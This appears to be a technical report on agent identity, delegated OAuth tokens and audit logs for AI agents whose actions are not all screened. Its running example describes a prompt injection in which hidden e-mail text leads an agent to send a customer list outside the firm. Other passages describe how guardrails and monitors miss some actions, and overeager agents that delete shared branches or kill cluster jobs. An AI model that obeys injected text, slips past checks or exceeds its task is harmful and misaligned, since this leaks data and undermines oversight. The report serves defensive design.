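# Audit logging and authentication for AI agents whose actions are not all screened

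## What it means when an agent's actions are not all screened

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop, calling tools that affect outside systems, for example to send e-mail, edit files, query a database or pay an invoice. Operators can limit what it does by screening, an automatic or human check that can stop a request or an action before it takes effect. Authentication proves which agent, program or person is making a request, and authorization separately determines whether that party may do what it asks. An audit log is a lasting record of who did what, when, with which arguments and under which permission. In many deployments, screening covers only the incoming request, and the operator relies on authentication and the audit log for the agent's later actions.

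### From one message to forty actions

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a large language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions and usually writes the log.

In the cycle that Pirch and colleagues describe, the harness, which they call the "agent runtime", assembles a prompt from standing instructions, stored memory, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, which is a request to use a tool with its arguments, the harness extracts the tool's name and arguments, runs the tool, appends the result to the list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model. The cycle ends when it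 reaches a maximum number of steps or when the model signals that it has finished. The cycle includes checks only where someone has added them.

Suppose a mail-order firm gives an agent access to its order database, support mailbox and payment system. An employee types, "Find the customers we charged twice in September, refund them and let them know." An input check finds no forbidden requests and correctly lets the message through. The agent then makes 40 tool calls. Calls 1 to 6 query the database, calls 7 to 17 open eleven customers' e-mails, call 18 exports the customer table to a working file, calls 19 to 29 issue eleven refunds, and calls 30 to 40 send eleven replies.

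At call 12 the agent opens the e-mail from a fraudster, who has added a line in white text asking for the full customer list. At call 35 the agent answers that e-mail and attaches the file. In its final message, it truthfully tells the employee that it has refunded eleven customers and written to each of them. Security researchers call the fraudster's trick prompt injection, in which the model treats text in the material that the agent reads as an instruction.

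An agent can cause harm even when nobody intends it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post on the company's coding agent, lists overeager behaviour and honest mistakes alongside prompt injection as causes of dangerous actions. In one of its examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent moved to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. An input check would not have flagged the request.

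### Where a check can sit

The loop has five natural places for a check. The table shows what a check in each place examines and what it misses.

| Position | What the check examines | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | The request, before the loop starts | Everything the agent does afterwards |
| Retrieved content | Documents that the harness fetches for the prompt | The agent's own mistakes, and text that arrives later through a tool |
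| Tool call | The tool's name and arguments, before the tool runs | Harm that only a series of calls adds up to, and often the origin of the arguments |
| Tool result | What the tool returned, before the model reads it | The effect of that call, which has already happened |
| Final answer | The text meant for the user | Every effect of every call |

In the refund task, a check on tool results could have caught the problem at call 12 if it recognised the hidden line, and a check on tool calls could have caught it at call 35, where the attachment and the outside address were both visible. Checks at the other positions had no realistic chance of catching it.

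Even a check on each tool call relies on partial information. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the model's own explanations. Anthropic removed these so that hostile text could not reach the classifier and the agent could not talk it into a bad decision. As a result, when an agent asks to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

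Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that a system should decide whether to authorize each tool call. They appeal to complete mediation, an old security principle under which a system checks every attempted access at the point of use instead of trusting a broad credential issued at the start. They also list limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions among the main unsolved problems, so a system that checks all 40 calls could still approve each one and allow a harmful combined effect.

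### What common frameworks check

Developers seldom write a harness from nothing. They build on a framework, and its defaults decide a good deal of what goes unchecked.

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, an input check runs only for the first agent in a chain and an output check only for the agent that produces the final answer, according to *Guardrails and human review*. Developers can attach checks to individual tools, or mark a tool so that the run pauses until someone approves the call. A tool with neither runs when the agent calls it. OpenAI advises developers not to rely on input and output checks alone if they want a check around every custom tool call.

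OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the documentation for the JavaScript version, discloses two more gaps. By default, the input check runs at the same time as the agent to save time, so the model may already have used tools by the time the check flags the input. The tool checks also do not cover hosted tools or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying patches. Omitting the shell tool leaves a large gap because shell commands can do nearly anything the machine can do.

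LangChain, an open-source framework, offers hooks (places where developers can insert their own code) before the agent starts, after it finishes, and around each model call and tool call. The built-in check for personal data in LangChain's *Guardrails*, however, examines only user messages by default, and the settings that extend it to the model's output and tool results are off. A mail-order firm that added this check and changed nothing else would inspect the employee's one-sentence message but none of the customer records that move through the next 40 calls.

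Anthropic's toolkit, the Claude Agent SDK, is nominally stricter. It evaluates every tool call in up to six steps: the developer's hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules, and finally a callback, a function the developer writes to decide any calls still open. In the default mode, it denies any call that needs approval and gets none. But a call that an allow rule approves never reaches the callback, so any checks there are "silently bypassed", in Anthropic's words. One permission mode approves almost every call that reaches it, and any further agents that the first one starts inherit that mode. Hooks still run for calls that these settings approve, so they are the better place for checks that must not be skipped.

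Other vendors show the same pattern. Microsoft supports checks at four points in its Foundry platform, but labels the two for tool calls and tool responses as previews. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* includes checks on tool calls and their results but describes input and output checks as the most common. Closer coverage is possible. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* runs checks before and after every model call inside the loop, and a Microsoft specification defines eight interception points between an agent's startup and its shutdown. The gap therefore results mostly from which checks operators choose to switch on.

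### Why actions go unscreened

Some of the reasons for leaving actions unscreened are sensible. A check by a second AI model adds delay and expense to each call. A check by fixed patterns can be quick, and *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), which presents a firewall for tool calls, reports a median of 8.3 milliseconds in tests. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier handles the approvals that a user would otherwise give, but edits to files inside the project folder skip the classifier so that routine coding does not slow down. Anthropic relies on a record of those edits instead of a check, on the grounds that developers can review them later through version control, which keeps every earlier state of the files.

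People become less attentive as they review more permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic had one prompt in each session show a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

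These are a vendor's figures in support of its own product. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so 13.6% may well be too low for an engineer working on a live database. Still, an employee who clicks "approve" 40 times in a row has not really screened the refund task.

False alarms are another reason for this. Anthropic's classifier first applies a fast filter that leans toward blocking, then reviews whatever the filter flagged more slowly. On 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, Anthropic found that the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% and the two stages together 0.4%. At those rates, if all 40 calls of the refund task were screened, the filter alone would wrongly block three or four calls per task, and the two stages together would wrongly block about one call every six tasks.

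Users would not tolerate the first for long. But the second stage also raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate after the second stage could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic does not recommend the classifier as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Rule-based checks have a milder version of this problem. Yuan and colleagues' firewall wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all ordinary database queries that resembled an attack pattern. It blocked all 48 attacks in a set its designers compiled themselves, which is weak evidence about attacks they did not think of. They acknowledge that it may miss new variants.

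Some actions never pass the checkpoint. Yuan and colleagues intercept calls inside the client software that connects to the model, so they miss any request that leaves by another route. Anthropic warns of a similar gap in its file rules. A rule can bar the agent's editing tools from a folder, but a script that the agent runs can still open and write to the files there. If the refund agent had written a short program to send its eleven replies, a check on tool calls would have screened only one request, to run a file. Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge what such a script will do, which helps when the classifier can work that out from the session so far.

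Finally, testers turn checks off on purpose to see how a model behaves without them. Trajectory Labs did this for part of an Anthropic-commissioned comparison of the July 2026 versions of coding agents.

### Preventing, detecting and recovering

Security engineers classify controls by what they do. Preventive controls stop an action before it takes effect, detective controls reveal that something has happened, and recovery controls limit or repair the damage. Screening is preventive, while reviewing a log is detective. The log also supports recovery, because nobody can undo an action without knowing what it was.

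In the refund task, suppose a supervisor reads the log the next morning and notices the entry for call 35. The time between the action and its discovery is the detection delay, during which the fraudster has the customer list and the firm doesn't know. The firm can then use the log to limit the damage. The entries for calls 19 to 29 give the amount and recipient of each refund, so the firm can try to reverse any that went wrong. The entry for call 35 gives the address that received the file. The firm can warn its customers, but it cannot get the list back.

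There is a reasonable case for investing in detection and recovery anyway. In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude from the growth in misuse and malfunction incidents that efforts to prevent harm are not enough by themselves. Their principles for managing agents include traceable identity and auditability, but they list runtime assurance and interruptibility separately, so an operator with traceable identity and auditability may still lack the other two.

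Authentication belongs partly on each side of this division. It helps with prevention by refusing unknown parties. The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied receive messages through a gateway that filters who may talk to them, and the firm's payment system will reject a refund request that arrives without a valid credential. Authentication also makes log entries attributable. An entry for call 35 that names only "the support mailbox" does not show whether an employee, the refund agent or some other program sent the file. Giving the agent a separate, verified identity makes the sender clear in the log.

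Neither authentication nor audit logging involves judging the action itself. Surapani and colleagues call authentication necessary but insufficient, because knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may perform this action for this person. Authorization helps but does not fully solve the problem. The refund agent had permission to send e-mail and to read the customer table, and it used both permissions. At call 35, the mail server accepted a genuine credential and the log recorded the call accurately, but the customer list was still sent outside the company.

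Even a complete log does not stop an agent's actions. Yuan and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise customer feedback. Injected text leads it to issue a database command that deletes the audit table, and software that records the call only after the attempt cannot prevent the deletion. Anthropic describes a long session in its own offices in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. According to Anthropic, the classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Authentication and logging alone would have accurately recorded which agent destroyed the jobs but would not have prevented the loss.

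## Establishing which agent acted and on whose authority

In the refund task, the firm's mail server accepted call 35 because the request carried a valid credential. An investigator reading the server's log will want to know which program made the request and which person authorized the program to make it. The kind of credential the firm gave the agent mostly determines whether the log records both facts.

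### Four ways to give an agent access

The quickest way to authenticate an agent is with an API key, a long secret string that a program sends with each request. Suppose the firm uses one key for its refund agent, its stock-ordering agent and a nightly reporting script. The mail server logs the name of the key, so any of the three programs could have made call 35. The investigator may be able to narrow it down by the time and network address, but would still be guessing.

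The firm could also let the agent work through the employee's own login session. The log entry would then carry her name and look exactly as if she had sent the file herself. This is arguably worse than the shared key, because the log points to a person who may have done nothing wrong.

A service account is an account that belongs to a program. If an agent that issues refunds is the only user of the account, the log shows that the agent acted but not which employee asked for the refunds. If five employees have refund tasks running at once, the log does not show which refunds belong to which task.

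The last arrangement gives each agent, or each run of an agent, its own identity and separately records the person it is working for.

| Arrangement | What the log shows for call 35 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Key shared by many agents | Some program that holds the key | Which program, which run, and for whom |
| Employee's own token | The employee | Whether she or the agent acted |
| Service account | The refund agent | Which employee and which run |
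| Separate identity plus delegated authority | The refund agent, or one run of it, and the employee | Why the agent sent the file |

Few organisations treat agents as having their own identities. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and research, 21.9% of organisations do so, while 45.6% run agents on shared API keys. The figures are second-hand, and firms may disagree about what counts as a separate identity, but shared keys are clearly common.

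The most detailed proposal for replacing static API keys is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Its authors work at Okta, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and other companies. The draft calls static API keys an antipattern for agent identity because they convey no identity, work for anyone who copies them, usually stay valid for a long time and are awkward to replace. It describes an "Agent Identity Management System" (AIMS), which requires each agent to have exactly one identifier and a credential that cryptographically proves control of it.

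An agent needs to obtain that first credential without being given a secret beforehand, such as a password stored in a file. For this, AIMS borrows from workload identity, a set of methods that large computing systems already use to identify running programs. When the refund agent starts, a provisioning service examines evidence about it, such as which machine it runs on, which software image it came from and which system launched it. If the evidence satisfies the firm's policy, the service issues a short-lived credential, which the agent renews automatically.

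There is less agreement on what a single identity should cover. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous processes. An investigator might care about the configuration, if its instructions were bad, or about the one process that read the fraudster's e-mail. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that at their San Francisco meeting, the IETF groups working on this were still discussing the difference between a piece of software and an instance of it.

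A platform that creates thousands of agents also cannot easily register each one with every service it might call, and a single credential for all of them hides which agent did what. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an Anthropic employee, proposes that a service establish trust in the platform's issuer once for each customer. The issuer then signs a statement for each agent, containing an identifier that the platform never reassigns. If identifiers were reused, an investigator could mistake an earlier agent's log entries for a later agent's.

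### Delegated access, step by step

Each agent's separate identity shows which agent acted. AIMS uses OAuth 2.0 to record on whose authority it acted. OAuth 2.0 is the framework behind the web page where you choose whether to let an application access your calendar. The procedure for the refund agent is as follows.

1. The harness sends the employee's browser to the firm's authorization server, the system that issues permissions, with a list of the permissions the agent needs.
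2. The employee signs in on that server and approves the list. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a sign-in method that resists phishing, such as a passkey. Her password never reaches the agent.
3. The server records the grant, meaning the permission she has just given, and returns a temporary code to the harness through the browser.
4. The harness sends the code back to the server directly and authenticates the agent with the agent's own credential. Step 2 proved who the employee was, and this step proves which agent is collecting the permission.
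5. The server exchanges the code for an access token, a short-lived signed document that carries both identities.
6. The harness attaches the token to its request to the mail server. The mail server verifies the signature, checks that the token is current and intended for it, and decides whether the permission covers the request.

Some tokens are just reference numbers with no readable content. The mail server looks these up with the authorization server.

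A readable token for the refund task might contain these fields, with the values simplified:

| Field | Example value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The firm's authorization server | Who issued the token |
| `sub` (subject) | employee-4471 | The person for whom the agent acts |
| `client_id` (actor) | refund-agent | The agent that obtained the token |
| `aud` (audience) | mail-server | The service that may accept it |
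| `scope` | mail.read, mail.send | What the agent may do there |
| `exp` (expiry) | 09:40, ten minutes after issue | When the token stops working |
| `jti` (token identifier) | 7f3a91 | A label that logs can use for this token |
| `cnf` (confirmation) | Fingerprint of a public key | The key that the sender must prove it holds |

If the mail server copies the subject and the actor into its log, as AIMS requires, the entry for call 35 shows that the refund agent acted for employee 4471. An agent that runs on a schedule and not for a user can obtain a token on its own behalf, and its log entries should then not name an employee.

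A permission can also be much broader than the task it is used for. In the same token, "mail.send" lets the agent write to anyone and attach anything, but the employee only asked it to write to customers about a refund, and the token doesn't record that limit.

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South, Samuele Marro and colleagues argued that when people delegate authority to an AI agent, outsiders need to be able to verify the delegation and trace it back to a human. Their design extends existing sign-in standards with a token for the user, a token for the agent, and a delegation token in which the user authorizes that agent within stated limits. They also proposed translating permissions that users give in ordinary language into fixed, auditable access rules.

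The first proposal is close to what AIMS now describes, although AIMS puts both identities into one access token. The second remains open. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn the agent's task into a list of permissions, but they don't cover how. A person or model still has to translate "refund them and let them know" into permissions, and a mistake there produces a valid token with the wrong limits.

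### Tokens that only the agent can use

Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Kasselman and colleagues give the example of an attacker who finds a token in a log file or a crash dump and uses it for a new transaction. The service would log the attacker's request under the agent's name.

Binding the token to a key closes much of this gap. The agent holds a cryptographic key pair and keeps the private key secret. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token, in the `cnf` field of the example. With each request, the harness sends a short statement about the request, signed with the private key. The mail server checks the signature and compares the public key with the fingerprint. A thief who has copied only the token cannot produce the signature.

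The agent can give this proof when it opens an encrypted connection, with both sides presenting certificates. If a proxy or load balancer between them ends the connection and starts a new one, the service no longer sees the agent's certificate. Signing each message works even through such intermediaries, but someone may capture a signed message and send it again. Kasselman and colleagues therefore recommend short lifetimes, unique identifiers and signatures tied to the particular request. However, one common way of signing a web request covers the path but omits the server's name and the type of operation unless the developer adds them.

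Large services face a similar problem internally. A payment system may pass a request through a dozen small programs, and an attacker could steal the agent's access token from any program that receives it. AIMS suggests exchanging the access token for a transaction token when the request enters the system. The transaction token fixes details such as the amount, so someone who steals the token for a €40 refund cannot change the amount to €4,000.

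None of this helps once an intruder controls the machine on which the harness runs, because the intruder can make the harness sign requests. Special hardware can keep the private key from being copied, but it will generally still sign for software that has access to it. A key-bound token is good evidence that a request came from the environment holding the key, but the investigator has to establish separately who controlled that environment.

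### Passing authority to a sub-agent

The refund agent might delegate the eleven replies to a second agent that specialises in writing to customers. If the refund agent hands over its own token, the second agent can also read the whole support mailbox, and the mail server will attribute everything the second agent does to the refund agent.

OAuth has a procedure called token exchange for this situation. The refund agent presents its token to the authorization server and requests a new one for the sub-agent, with permission to send but not to read. The new token keeps the employee as the subject. Its `act` field identifies the sub-agent as the current actor and can include the refund agent as the previous one, so the token records the delegation chain, the sequence of parties through which authority passed. Each step should narrow the permissions, a rule that Otsuka and colleagues call scope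 attenuation.

Narrowing a token's permissions prevents harm only if the operator picks the right limit. In the refund task, the fraudster was one of the eleven people the agent had to answer, so restricting the token to those recipients would not have stopped call 35. Forbidding attachments would have stopped it, if the mail server offered such a permission.

The chain also needs a record outside the token, because the token expires within minutes. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes delegation records that state who passed authority to whom, with what scope and under what constraints. Later parties may add to the chain but may not remove or reorder earlier records. The paper also calls for a separate record of each change in permission, such as an approval, a narrowing or an expiry, so that an auditor can work out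 what the sub-agent was allowed to do at 09:36.

Existing methods become unreliable as delegation chains get longer. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles a single delegation well but lacks support for several in a row, and that no deployed standard lets a service verify such a chain. Verification is harder still when the chain crosses between companies. If the sub-agent belongs to a courier firm and calls on a third company's agent, each authorization server has to accept statements from servers it does not control. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, notes that existing mechanisms assume one trust domain and few delegations. AIMS points to specifications that let an agent convert a token from one organisation into a grant that another accepts, but an operator today would have to get every partner to support the same specifications.

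### Where the standards stand

By 9 September 2026 the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, but AIMS is not yet a standard and may change.

In *Assembly Required*, an IDPro article for identity professionals, Jeff Lombardo describes new proposals that kept reinventing token formats and credential lifecycles. He calls the problem "an assembly gap". He argues that an agent is one more kind of running program and that the industry already has the parts it needs.

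Otsuka and colleagues disagree sharply, arguing that the gaps are structural and that more engineering effort alone will not close them, because agents behave unpredictably, can be copied and cross organisational boundaries. Lombardo seems right about one agent acting for one employee inside one firm. The steps above use technology that has been in service for years, so a firm that still shares API keys can stop doing so without further research. Otsuka and colleagues have the stronger case on long delegation chains and on whether an authenticated agent will behave as declared.

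They also criticised an earlier version of AIMS for leaving its security sections unfinished. The July version's security section is mostly references to the security considerations in the specifications it combines. That is too little for a document whose main contribution is the combination, because combining sound specifications can create weaknesses that none of them has alone.

The United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), for a possible demonstration project. The project would use commercially available products and aim to produce a practical guide, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The comment period ran until 2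 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk on NIST's next steps dated 10 November, reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. The concept paper gives operators a list of topics but no instructions for configuring an agent.

### A click in the agent's window and a grant for one action

Many agents pause before a sensitive action and ask the user to confirm. Suppose the refund agent had done so at call 35, asking "Send reply to customer?", and the employee had clicked "Allow". The harness's log would then record that she approved.

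This log line is weak evidence because the harness that wrote it also drew the window, registered the click and sent the e-mail. If the harness has a bug, or an intruder has altered it, the window may have shown something other than what the harness sent. The line also may not record what she saw. In this case, the window never mentioned the attachment.

Kasselman and colleagues say an agent must not treat a confirmation in its own interface as sufficient authorization. The confirmation has to lead to a grant from the authorization server. They suggest a protocol in which the server contacts the user through a separate channel, such as a notification in an authenticator app on her phone. She approves or declines there, so the agent cannot produce the approval itself.

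Besides a separate route, the firm needs each approval to cover a specific action. If she is asked only whether the agent may send mail, her approval in the notification again covers any recipient and any file. To be useful evidence about call 35, the grant has to specify the recipient, the message, and the file, which is identified by a cryptographic fingerprint that changes whenever the contents do. The mail server can then compare the grant with the request and refuse if the harness has substituted another file.

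Several drafts try to link an agent's actions to the authorization behind them. In *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, the server shows the user a description of the intended operation and issues the token only after she confirms it. The token may also carry a reference to her original instruction. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) compares the exact bytes of the request at two points. One signed record fixes the request that the system authorized before the agent sent it, and a second fixes a fingerprint of the request as recorded on sending. If the two differ, an auditor knows that something changed in between. The second record is only as trustworthy as the component that observed the sending, and the draft comes from a vendor without a working group's backing.

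Specific grants also take up people's time, and an employee who had to approve eleven e-mails on her phone would probably grow less careful, as Anthropic's testers did. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this kind of approval can keep up with the pace of autonomous agents, and Kasselman and colleagues admit that their proposed protocol fits poorly with mid-task confirmations. An approval that can stop a particular e-mail is also a form of screening. It makes sense for a few actions with serious consequences, such as sending a file outside the company, but the rest will have to run under broader grants.

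### What correct authentication does not prove

If the firm did everything above except require approval for individual e-mails, the fraudster's hidden line would still work, and each resulting request would carry a genuine token and a correct signature.

Surapani and colleagues describe this as a version of the confused deputy, an old security problem in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. They separate the path of authority from the origin of the content that prompted the action, two things a credential tends to merge. Here the authority ran properly from the employee through the agent to the mail server, but the content came from a stranger's e-mail. A sound decision at call 35 would have needed both pieces of information, and the example token has no field for the content's origin.

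Keeping credentials away from the model provides only limited protection. AIMS forbids giving the model access to them, so that hostile text cannot trick it into revealing a token. But the fraudster did not need to see the token, because the harness attached it automatically when the model requested an e-mail.

If someone steals a refund agent's credential and uses it, the log names the agent even though someone else made the request. A short credential lifetime limits the damage even if nobody notices the theft and revokes the credential, but one that lasts ten minutes still gives the thief enough time to download a customer table.

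Knowing an agent's identity also does little to predict what it will do next. Otsuka and colleagues explain that the same model can produce different outputs from identical inputs, and that workload identity authenticates the container but not its content. An operator can learn somewhat more by recording a fingerprint of the agent's standing instructions, which would expose a change to them. The fraudster's line would not change that fingerprint, because it arrived in an e-mail during the run. An investigator can use the token to find the right agent and the right run, but not to determine whether call 35 was a mistake, a manipulation or what the employee wanted.

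### The privacy objection

The details that make an action traceable can also expose the person who requested it. Flanagan, who writes about digital identity, worries about identifiers that let different services connect one person's activities. Web tracking already does this to some extent, but an agent's requests can reveal more than a page visit. Her example is someone who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline that receives the whole instruction learns about the medical condition, the budget and the job search. If the same identifier also appears at a pharmacy and a recruitment site, someone could combine the records to learn even more about that person.

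One reply is that a service often does not need the person's name. Flanagan herself observes that a service can identify software as an agent without identifying its user, and can establish the agent's authority without knowing who granted it. The airline needs to know that payment is authorized and whose name to put on the ticket. A site that only displays fares needs neither. An authorization server can also give each service a different identifier for the same user, so that the airline and the pharmacy cannot match their records by identifier.

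Kasselman and colleagues also want tokens to carry as little personal information as possible and to work only at the intended service. They recommend that services log a token's identifier or fingerprint instead of the token itself. If even the token's fields would reveal too much, they prefer tokens without readable content. But if a service has to ask the authorization server about each of these tokens, the requests show that server's operator where the agent is active. The information then goes to one company instead of many, which is an improvement only if the user trusts that company.

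The objection is weaker for the mail-order firm, because its employee is doing her job on its systems and it already knows who works there. The firm should still keep her identity from outside services that don't need it. For a personal agent, the conflict is harder to avoid, because the stable identifiers that let an investigator connect actions across services also make tracking possible. A reasonable compromise is for the authorization server to hold the link between the separate identifiers and disclose it only when someone investigates a particular incident. Flanagan's concern then becomes who may demand that link and on what grounds, which has to be settled outside these token formats.

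## What an audit log has to record

Once the firm has given its agents separate identities and delegated tokens, an investigator can establish that the refund agent made call 35 on behalf of employee 4471. Whether the call was acceptable depends on other facts, such as who received the e-mail and what the attached file contained. The investigator will have those facts only if a program recorded them at the time.

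### Five questions about an action

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from what an auditor needs to determine. In its example, an agent reads customer records and sends an e-mail, and the next day the recipient reports that the e-mail disclosed something it should not have. The auditor has to determine what the agent did, in what context, whether it broke a stated rule, who was responsible, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. An auditor might be able to answer four of these questions from a log but not the fifth, so the paper defines five dimensions of auditability, each with two measures.

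| Reviewer's question | Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions that have an entry; share of the needed fields present in those entries |
| In what context? | Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases visible in the log; total length of the missing phases |
| Did it break a rule? | Policy checkability | Share of rules that the log can settle; time from a violation until the log can reveal it |
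| Who was responsible? | Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started the task; average length of chain recovered |
| Is the evidence trustworthy? | Evidence integrity | Grade of protection against changes; time needed to verify it |

It is easy to confuse the two measures of action recoverability. The action coverage rate counts entries and the record fidelity looks inside them:

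- Action coverage rate = relevant actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all relevant actions
- Record fidelity = the average, over the recorded actions, of needed fields recorded ÷ needed fields

Suppose a reviewer needs eight fields to reconstruct each of the refund agent's 40 calls. If the log has an entry for every call but only two of the eight fields, its coverage is 100% and its fidelity 25%. If it has complete entries for calls 1 to 20 and then stops, coverage is 50% and fidelity 100%. (The coverage figure also requires a count of what the agent really did, which has to come from somewhere other than the log.)

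Fidelity is an average, so it can be high even when the one important entry is incomplete. If 39 entries are complete and the entry for call 35 lacks only the recipient and the attachment, fidelity is still 99.4%. A firm that uses this measure should calculate it separately for the actions that could do serious damage.

Lifecycle coverage concerns which stages of a run the log records. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which a policy check blocks an agent's e-mail, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the final e-mail, the auditor can't tell whether it was an ordinary message or a successful attempt to get around the check.

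The refund task has roughly five phases: six database queries, eleven e-mails opened, one export, eleven refunds and eleven replies. If the log omits the opened e-mails, coverage is 80% and the gap is eleven steps long. If it omits the export, coverage is still 80% and the gap is only one step, but that step created the file that later left the company. The gap measure shows how much is missing, but not how much it matters. Nian and colleagues also admit that their coverage measure does not distinguish a phase that never happened from one that went unrecorded. Markers at the start and end of each phase might help tell them apart.

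The test for responsibility is how much of the delegation chain the log recovers. If a sub-agent sent the replies and the log names only that sub-agent, not the refund agent or the employee, the log recovers one of three links and the action does not count as attributed.

The time measure under policy checkability ends when the violation can be determined from the log, even if nobody has read it, so it is shorter than a firm's detection delay. If the harness logs call 35 one second after the e-mail goes out and a supervisor reads the entry the next morning, the measure is one second and the detection delay is most of a day.

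Nian and colleagues call a run auditable when seven of the ten measures meet thresholds that the operator chooses. The other three, the two times and the average chain length, indicate how much work the audit will take. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on choosing the thresholds and have not yet used the framework for a complete audit of a deployed system, so for now it is more useful as a checklist than as a score.

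### A full entry and a poor one

The table gives two possible log entries for call 35. The full entry adds fields for context and result to sample records from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), which continues the work of Nian and colleagues.

| Field | Full entry | Poor entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 October 2026, 09:36:12 | 2 October 2026, 09:36:12 |
| Correlation identifier | refund-0412 | Missing |
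| Agent | refund-agent, version 2.4, run 88 | support mailbox |
| Acting for | employee-4471 | Missing |
| Tool | send_email on mail-server | send_email |
| Recipient | j.marsh@example.net | Missing |
| Message answered | m-1207, opened at call 12 | Missing |
| Text | Fingerprint 9b41…, copy in a restricted store | Missing |
| Attachment | customers.csv, 6.2 MB, fingerprint 41d7…, created at call 18 | Missing |
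| Permission | Token 7f3a91, scope mail.send, allowed | Missing |
| Checks and approvals | None; first attempt | Missing |
| Result | Accepted as message s-5530 | success |

A reviewer learns from the poor entry that an e-mail left the support mailbox at 09:36. Both entries count equally toward the coverage rate. But the poor entry doesn't show who received the message or that it had an attachment, so the firm has no reason to suspect a leak and no address to investigate. The reviewer also can't determine whether the e-mail was a second attempt after a block, whether it broke a rule about attachments, or whether an employee or a program sent it. Four of the five questions remain unanswered. The fifth, whether anyone has changed the entry since, depends on protections such as signatures, which neither column includes.

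The full entry has two fields that are easy to leave out, the message the agent was answering and the call that created the attachment. With them the reviewer can go back to message m-1207, find the line in white text, and see that the file came from the export at call 18. Surapani and colleagues likewise include evidence of where a tool call's content came from in their description of the call. The two fields give the reviewer good reason to suspect prompt injection and a place to look, though they don't prove that the hidden line caused the e-mail.

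### How one missing field can defeat a whole class of rules

Nian and colleagues limit their result to structural rules, such as "This tool requires the user's prior approval", which a program can check against recorded fields. The check can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log does not contain enough information to decide.

To decide whether a rule was followed, an auditor needs every field the rule requires to appear in the log entry for at least one of the steps that could help settle the question. If any required field is missing from all of those entries, the rule is undecidable.

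Suppose the firm's rule is that the agent may send attachments only to addresses inside the company. The auditor needs to know whether each e-mail had an attachment and who received it. If the log format has no field for the recipient, the auditor cannot tell whether any e-mail with an attachment followed the rule, however many entries the log has. The auditor also needs the recipient to check that the agent replied only to the customer who wrote, or that no customer got more than one message per refund.

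Nian and colleagues say that their result is not deep. It follows almost directly from their definition of "decidable", and it assumes that checking a rule always requires all of its fields. But an e-mail with no attachment complies with the firm's rule whoever received it, so the auditor can sometimes check compliance with fewer fields.

A firm can't make up for a missing field by logging more events or by adding the field after an incident. Investigators can sometimes infer the missing value from other surviving material, but not if it left no trace. It therefore makes sense to write the rules first, list the fields they require, and then choose the log format. Even then, a program won't be able to check compliance with rules that depend on meaning, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

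AIMS, the IETF draft on agent identity, has a gap of this kind. Its minimum for an audit record has seven items, which the related IETF draft by Munoz lists:

1. the authenticated agent identifier
2. the person or party who delegated authority
3. the resource or tool
4. the action requested and the authorization decision
5. a timestamp and correlation identifier
6. the assessed security or risk state
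7. any remediation or revocation

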